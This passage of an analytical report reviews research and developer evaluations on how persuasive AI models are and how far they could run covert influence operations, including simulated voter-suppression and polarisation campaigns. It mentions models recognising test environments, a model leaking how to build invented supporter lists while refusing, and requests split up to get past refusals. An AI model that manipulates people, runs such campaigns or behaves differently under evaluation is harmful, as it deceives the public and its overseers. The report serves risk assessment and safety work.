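The policy results are the most relevant to influence operations. Both versions of the model beat the cards on the two belief measures and on petitions, but the difference in donations was small enough to be chance. The petition result depends partly on the belief results, because participants only saw a petition that matched their final view. People the model had persuaded were asked to sign for its side, while those it had failed to persuade saw the opposite petition. Google's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, and the evidence is considerably stronger for beliefs than for behaviour.

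The odds ratios were highest in finance, reaching 4.76, largely because the finance cards were weak. Only 17% of people who read them strengthened their preference, compared with 58% of those who read the health cards. With the explicitly steered model, the figures were 49% for finance and 59% for health, so a larger share strengthened their preference in the health study even though the odds ratio there was close to 1. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference between domains. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions.

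If a developer sets its alert threshold as an odds ratio, the same model could pass the safety test when it competes with well-written cards and fail when it competes with dull ones.

In the health study, the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to.

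### Differences between countries

For every outcome in every domain, at least two of the three countries differed significantly. Indian participants differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy studies, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

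These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the study as a whole, but not whether the model was more or less persuasive in India. If people in one country donate more readily whatever they have just read, that country will have a higher donation rate even if the AI has no effect. The policy topics also differed. For example, Indian participants considered farm subsidies, while British participants considered taxes on private schools. Akbulut and colleagues do not give separate odds ratios for each country, which would have compared the model's persuasiveness more directly.

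A result from one country may not hold in another. Google's 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro relied on British participants, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the explicitly steered model's replies and in 8.8% of replies from the other model tested.

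The first model therefore used these tactics more than three times as often, but it got 49% of opponents to change sides, compared with 46% for the model told not to deceive, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the number of tactics a model uses is a poor guide to how many people it will persuade. Instructions to manipulate did, however, make the model more persuasive on one belief measure in finance and on both in health.

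Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of combinations they tested.

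The counts are uncertain. The automated judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time. On a small sample of these harder cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and laypeople's was slightly below zero. It is therefore risky to read much into small measured differences in how manipulative two models are.

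On this evidence, scanning transcripts for manipulative language would miss a good deal of what persuades people, though it would be faster and less expensive than human studies. The model without instructions to manipulate used few of the eight tactics and still clearly beat the cards on policy and finance.

Akbulut and colleagues also leave out much of what an influence operation does. They tested only text conversations between one person and a model. They did not assess the risk that someone would use a model to write deceptive content for a campaign, so their test almost entirely excludes posts and comments like Ludmila Savchuk's.

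### Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert thresholds for CBRN threats and cybersecurity. Manipulation is the only misuse risk in Google's framework for which it stayed below the threshold. Google DeepMind warns that its tests may not reveal everything the model can do, and that attackers could use the model at scale if it had no safeguards. In separate tests, the model could correctly identify when it was in a test environment. If a model detected a persuasion study and argued less forcefully, it would appear safer than it is, though nothing in the model card suggests that this happened.

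Google has since expanded the assessment. The manipulation threshold assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs about eleven pages, compared with about five for CBRN and two for cybersecurity. The entire manipulation section in the Gemini 3 Pro report was about three pages. The newer report also has a section on independent outside testing for manipulation.

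Google DeepMind evaluates Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, but has published no corresponding section on manipulation. The new protections that came with Gemini 3.7 Flash were also for CBRN and cyber misuse. If a later Gemini model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google will need to show that it can stop people from misusing the model, but it has published much less groundwork for that than for the other two risks.

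### Tests at xAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Other developers have started to test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation among the model's dual-use capabilities, which have both harmless and harmful applications, along with CBRN and cybersecurity. xAI had left manipulation out of its August 2025 framework.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes assessments of models from several developers. It sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and if a model crosses it, the laboratory recommends stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the laboratory says the developer should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025 the laboratory judged that most of the models it had tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, because they influenced people effectively, and that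 none had crossed the red line.

An update in early 2026 tested how well newer models could persuade other language models. This test is easy to repeat whenever a new model comes out, but, as with MakeMePay, the result depends on how easily the other model is persuaded.

The yellow line serves much the same purpose as Google's alert threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found that most models had crossed its yellow line, but four months later Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. The two organisations probably require different amounts of persuasion before they raise an alarm, since it seems unlikely that Google's model was so much less persuasive than the rest. There is no agreed scale for comparing the two thresholds.

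### What Google does differently for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Google starts with the cost of an attack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Experts estimated the cost of each phase, and Google DeepMind then estimated how much of that work AI could automate. The tests are meant to measure how much money a model would save an attacker.

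Google also checks whether a model can put the phases of an attack together. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard tasks that each tested a single step, which was enough to reach the alert threshold. It then completed none of the 13 challenges in a more realistic set, each of which simulated a whole attack. Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level.

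The Gemini 3 Pro report has nothing similar for manipulation. It doesn't estimate what a campaign costs or test a model running one from start to finish. The method would transfer fairly easily, because experts could estimate how many hours the Internet Research Agency's staff spent on each stage of a campaign.

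## How persuasive are current models in conversation?

In text conversations, the best recent models change people's political opinions more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Google's own tests compared a model with written cards, so they could not show how it compares with a skilled person.

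### Models against skilled persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to rely on information.

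The human persuaders had incentives to try hard. Even the random laypeople, recruited from an online research platform, could win a £10 bonus. The selected laypeople had finished in roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

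| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI average was 13.9. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

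The coaching was thorough. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

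### Why the models win

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also limited one group of models to roughly human writing speed and message length. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average message of 54 words, while models without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. With messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

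This suggests that the models are more persuasive than good debaters because they can say more, not because they argue better sentence for sentence. The unconstrained models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the constrained ones about 12. The constraint lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans and models did not differ significantly.

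The evidence that the number of claims affects persuasion is weaker than the evidence that the constraint does. The constraint changed length and speed together, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping length fixed. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but a long, fast message might also work by leaving people less time to think of objections. The software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Someone who could paste in stock arguments might do better.

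The constraint matters for an influence operation because a fake persona has to pass for a person. People would soon become suspicious if the invented farmer who opposes the dam answered every comment within a second and with 294 words. Participants rated the constrained models as more human-like. An operator who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to give up the models' lead over expert humans. A constrained model would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and probably much more persuasive than most of the writers the Internet Research Agency employed.

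*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation, which is that models sound more certain. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader pushed them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, at 45.7% against 35.4%. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and this partly accounted for its advantage. In the newer experiments, however, the models used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' lead, so certainty does not explain that lead even if it helped Claude in the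 quiz.

Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, had no significant overall lead over human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about 1 point with each further question, while human persuaders stayed equally effective. Participants seem to have learned to distrust the model, especially after they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers. This is easier to learn in a quiz than in politics, because people know some of the quiz answers.

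There is also some evidence that people find models convincing even when the models reason poorly. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), nine AI systems and 13 computer science students debated British politics. Readers ranked all nine systems above every student for persuasiveness, but a program that applied formal rules of argument ranked the systems much lower, and the students were competitive with them. The readers judged only excerpts, so the study does not show whose arguments would have changed their minds.

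### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The number of claims also helps explain the differences between models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The table shows how many points various changes added to a conversation's effect.

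| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training, all models together | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
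| Information about the person | 0.43 |

A model's size matters less to its persuasiveness than its post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. They found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which differ in their post-training. The newer version of GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the older one, though the two are probably the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be larger.

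The method of picking replies uses a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose which to send. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could modify a small model like this and run it privately, without an account that anyone could close. A developer that tests only its own most capable models would miss this risk.

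Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies, including storytelling. Two techniques that campaigners value did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

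### More claims, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Across all the 2025 conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment.

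Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A propagandist therefore has little reason to tell a model to lie, or to worry when it gets things wrong.

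Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found much the same in experiments on real elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based. People who already preferred its candidate became slightly more supportive, and opponents moved toward the candidate by a larger amount. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results.

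Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were told to stick to facts. Petrova reports in *AI can change political opinions* (2025) that chatbots in this study and the one in *Science* often had more effect than traditional methods such as television advertisements. Lin and colleagues measured people's opinions of the candidates and how they intended to vote, so the results do not show how many votes would have changed.

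### Does personal data help?

Researchers disagree about whether a model persuades people better when it is given information about them in advance. This matters for influence operations because an operator has to find or buy that information for each target.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, concluded that personalised messages are more persuasive. In their first experiment, participants compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advertisement for extraverts. The same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not of agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no significant difference. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky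 (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise found that people rated political advertisements that matched their own level of openness as more persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, got a different result when they measured changes of opinion. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, either for a general audience or tailored to a participant's demographics and politics. The general messages moved opinions by 6.20 points and the tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Using nine facts about a person worked no better than using one.

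Teeny and Matz replied that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for detailed psychological profiles, and that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the second point. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they answered the first by noting that campaigns often have demographic data but rarely know anyone's personality. They also argued that measuring opinion change was a strength of their study. This last point is a serious objection to part of the evidence for personalisation, because someone can like an advertisement without changing their mind.

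The best evidence that personalisation makes models more persuasive in conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the pairs where one did better than the other, but without them it did not differ significantly from a human. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without.

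The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are much larger than the study by Salvi and colleagues and deserve more weight. They tested three methods of personalisation, including one that trained models on people's demographics, politics and initial opinions. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Salvi and colleagues had only about 150 debates of each type, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was only just significant (p = 0.04).

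Personal data might add little to a conversation because people tell a chatbot what they think and why they object, so it can adapt without knowing anything about them beforehand. An operator can't adapt a post to thousands of readers this way. A detailed psychological profile could still prove useful, but nobody has tested one in an experiment as large as this. For now, an operator who wants to persuade people in conversation can do nearly as well without personal data.

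### Why earlier studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, when 0.2 usually counts as a small effect. An older review by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments with earlier forms of AI. It found that AI and humans were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

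The newer experiments differ from those in the meta-analysis in ways that would favour the model. They used more recent models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the comparisons also used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive than its message. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction, so the size of this advantage may depend on how the conversation works.

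The third difference is how much the models could write. Salvi and colleagues, whose study provides two of the twelve comparisons, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A similar limit later removed the models' lead over coached debaters, and GPT-4 without personal data also tied with its human opponents.

Results varied across the studies in the meta-analysis far more than chance would explain, so there are real differences between them that the average of 0.02 doesn't show. When Hölbling and colleagues looked for the causes, no single factor was significant by itself, but conversations did better than single messages once they also accounted for model type and topic. This is weak evidence because it rests on only twelve data points.

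The tie may still be a fair estimate for posts and comments, which made up most of the Internet Research Agency's output. The 2026 experiments, in which models beat experts, tested long conversations and not single messages. Even so, the 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments moved people by about 7 points on average.

### Getting people to act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a model could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

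Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. These figures are not directly comparable to points on an agreement scale. Akbulut and colleagues at Google found a much smaller increase, but they compared the model with one-sided cards rather than a neutral chat.

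The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures was to let the model combine all the others. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

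All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. That left only small differences in signing that changes in opinion could predict, so the result does not show that opinions and actions are unrelated. But a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other, and Google's threshold requires a model to change both. Bringing sympathisers onto the streets, as the Internet Research Agency did when it organised rallies, also requires something different from winning over opponents.

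### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues later followed up with the people who had talked to experts and newer models. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of them rated the same policy positions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

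An operator who reaches voters a few days before an election may not need an effect that lasts for months. Changing what a country thinks about its neighbour over several years would take repeated conversations, and none of these experiments tested whether the effects of such conversations add up. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, the models became less persuasive with each question, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how close they felt to the chatbot more than personalisation did. The chatbot gave advice and did not argue for a position, so the study does not show that such closeness would make people easier to persuade.

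The experiments share several conditions that help the persuader. Participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and gave the conversation their attention. They talked by text with a stranger, and no rival persuader joined in. Most studies measured the effect within minutes. The experiments don't measure how much of it would survive in ordinary life.

However, payment does not explain all of the participants' attention. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they continued for seven on average. This suggests that many people are happy to keep talking politics with a chatbot once they have agreed to start.

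## Which parts of an influence operation can a model carry out?

Current models can do most of the planning, writing and conversation in an influence operation. In simulations, the best models can also run a campaign with many fake accounts from start to finish. An operator on a real platform still needs accounts that the platform won't close, people who will read the posts, and a way to tell whether the campaign had any effect.

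### Planning

The Internet Research Agency learned from an American activist to concentrate on purple states. Any chatbot could now give the same advice in seconds, because it is common knowledge in American politics. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have already used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

People still decide what an operation is for. They may also need information that no model has learned. For example, a government that wants to stop a neighbour's dam project would like to know which ministers are privately wavering, and it needs diplomats or spies to find out.

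### Writing

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) is the best-known experiment on AI propaganda, but is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to write articles on the same topics as six English-language articles from covert foreign campaigns. They then asked Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

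GPT-3's propaganda was about 83% as effective as the real propaganda (19.1 versus 23.0 percentage points). These figures are changes in the share of people who agreed, not average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested how much a fluent English speaker could help by improving GPT-3's instructions, throwing out its weaker articles, or both. These steps made the text more persuasive and, under some conditions, as persuasive as the original propaganda, so an operation that used GPT-3 still had good reason to employ an editor.

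Newer work suggests that writing no longer limits an operation much. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed website that published significantly more after it started using AI. Its articles were as credible and persuasive to readers as before.

Both studies used articles, but most of Ludmila Savchuk's quota at the agency was comments. A comment that only has to make a discussion look busy is easier to write than a persuasive article, so a model can probably write such comments at least as well.

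### Personas and accounts

A model can invent a farmer who opposes the dam, along with his age, village, sense of humour and views on the price of feed, but the operator still needs an account to post from. That requires an email address or phone number, and an internet connection that doesn't reveal where the operator is. An operator can buy or steal these, as the agency did, but would still need them with a better model.

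Platforms also look at how accounts behave. Investigators can spot a network because its accounts log in from the same servers, post at the same moments or keep promoting one another. Better writing removes some clues, such as identical wording and mistakes that a native speaker wouldn't make, but it doesn't hide these patterns of behaviour. A model that controls the accounts could vary their behaviour as well as their wording, which is one reason some researchers expect detection to get harder.

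### Coordinating many accounts

The most prominent forecast of this kind comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms at once.

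Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages. In a swarm of AI-run accounts, twenty fake villagers could argue about football and the weather for months and agree only in opposing the dam. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about this kind of manufactured consensus. People often judge which beliefs are normal by what others around them seem to believe, so a swarm could influence them even if none of its posts contained a good argument. They also warn of mass harassment, attempts to discourage particular groups from voting, and large volumes of text written to end up in the training data of future models.

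The article is a forecast, and it does not report an experiment in which a swarm changed anyone's opinion. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, three of its authors, likewise write in an essay about it, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, that they "foresee" swarms acting in concert. Researchers have demonstrated some of the necessary abilities separately, including persuasive conversation. The forecast is that someone will combine them across many accounts and that platforms will fail to notice.

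Simulations provide some evidence that models can coordinate. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, filled a simulated social network with language models, some playing operators of an influence campaign and the others ordinary users. In the simplest version, the operators only had a common goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in the most organised version they discussed strategy and voted on it. The more organised the operators were, the more uniform their messages became and the more closely they timed their reposts. Telling them who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as the discussions and votes.

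An operator may therefore not need an elaborate command structure. But investigators look for uniform messages and closely timed reposts, so the best-coordinated network in this simulation might be the easiest to detect on a real platform. The ordinary users were also models, so the study can't show how people would respond.

### Reaching people and replying to them

A model can publish a thousand posts a day, but whether anyone sees them depends on the platform's ranking system and its users. The Internet Research Agency spent years building an audience for themed pages such as "Blacktivist". A model could do the daily work on such a page, but the operators would still have to wait for followers or pay for advertisements, and both give the platform more opportunities to examine the account.

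Credibility also takes time to build. A reader who likes the farmer's posts may wonder why nobody in the village has heard of him. The agency partly got around this by recruiting real Americans. A model could write the messages that recruit such people, but the operation would still depend on them.

Models' clearest advantage over the agency's staff is in replying to people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can match coached debaters even when limited to human speed and message length. An operation could use models to hold conversations of that quality with thousands of people at once, if it could get them to answer.

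### Finding out whether it worked

A model can easily track likes and comments, as the agency's staff did. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run constant A/B tests, showing two versions of a message to similar groups and keeping the more successful one. Success on social media usually means more clicks, shares or replies. A swarm that optimises for replies might become very good at starting arguments without persuading anyone.

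To learn whether opinions changed, an operator would need to survey people who saw the campaign and similar people who didn't. A model could write the questionnaire and analyse the answers, but finding respondents costs money and is hard to do secretly, particularly in a foreign country.

### Running a whole campaign

Anthropic has tested whether its models can combine all these stages. The test simulates several social media platforms and gives the model tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track the results. The model receives a goal and must run a campaign over several simulated weeks, adapting to account bans and limits on how often it can post.

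In one scenario, the model must reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate by making a campaign look like a spontaneous movement. In the other, it must work out which demographic divisions in a country could cause conflict, then inflame them with emotional messages written for each group. Anthropic measures what the model can do with a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests.

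The first results came in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks when tested without safeguards, and that both would still need substantial human direction. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, the model met 59.5% of 70 criteria in the voter suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario, an average of just under 51%. Its main weaknesses were in running the operation rather than writing for it: managing personas and networks, coordinating the delivery of content, and manipulating people on a large scale. Outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

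Anthropic later changed the test and began scoring it out of 32. The table shows results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. (The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) Each model attempted each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, which differed in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. The scores are medians at the hardest level.

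| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic compares these scores with two tiers of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

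Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model came close to the maximum score, so the test no longer distinguishes well between models near the threshold. Second, other copies of Claude played the people whom the campaign was meant to influence. Parts of Tier 2 depend on whether people come to trust the model and whether their new beliefs last, and a test with simulated people can't measure either.

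Both reasons are sound, but they don't make the result reassuring. A model that scores near the top of a test may be far more capable than the test can measure. Using Claude as the audience could bias the result in either direction, because Claude might be unusually receptive to a similar model's arguments or unusually quick to recognise them.

The scores behind the different verdicts also look close. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. Yet in the September comparison, Opus 5 was only 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.1 on polarisation, though it was 6 points behind on voter suppression. Anthropic does not give the score range for Tier 2 in the September card, so readers can't tell how close Opus 5 came to that tier.

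Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model scored slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the campaign test. Anthropic has since released the more capable Mythos 5.2, whose system card also covers influence campaigns (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Scores on the campaign test are already close to the maximum, so a stronger model has little room to score higher.

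The environment leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real operation. Its account bans imitate the behaviour of platforms, but no investigators study the network for weeks and share findings with other companies. The test also doesn't establish how much money or staff time the model would save. It is unclear whether the 10% in Tier 2 refers to hours, decisions or steps, which matters because an operator can make the most important decision, choosing the target, in ten minutes.

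### How much refusals help

With their normal training, the models refused to run these campaigns at all. This suggests Claude would refuse someone who openly asks it to suppress votes, but an operator can split the work into requests that look more innocent.

Anthropic also tests this with simulated conversations in which a user works towards a harmful goal step by step. In April, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of conversations about influence operations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. Mythos 5.1 scored 90% in a similar test on elections, although it declined nearly every harmful request that came as a single message. In one case, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of invented supporters. The model refused each time, but while explaining why, it described how to construct such a list.

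A model that cooperates in only one conversation out of ten can't run a campaign lasting weeks, which needs it to cooperate hundreds of times. That rate may be enough for a person who runs the campaign and uses the model mainly as a writer and adviser. The operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) relied on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, so the people behind them did not have the model that did best in the simulation.

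Refusals matter even less for open-weight models, because users can train them to stop refusing. Anthropic's helpful-only results are a better guide to what an operator could do with an open-weight model of similar ability.

### What should "sophisticated" mean?

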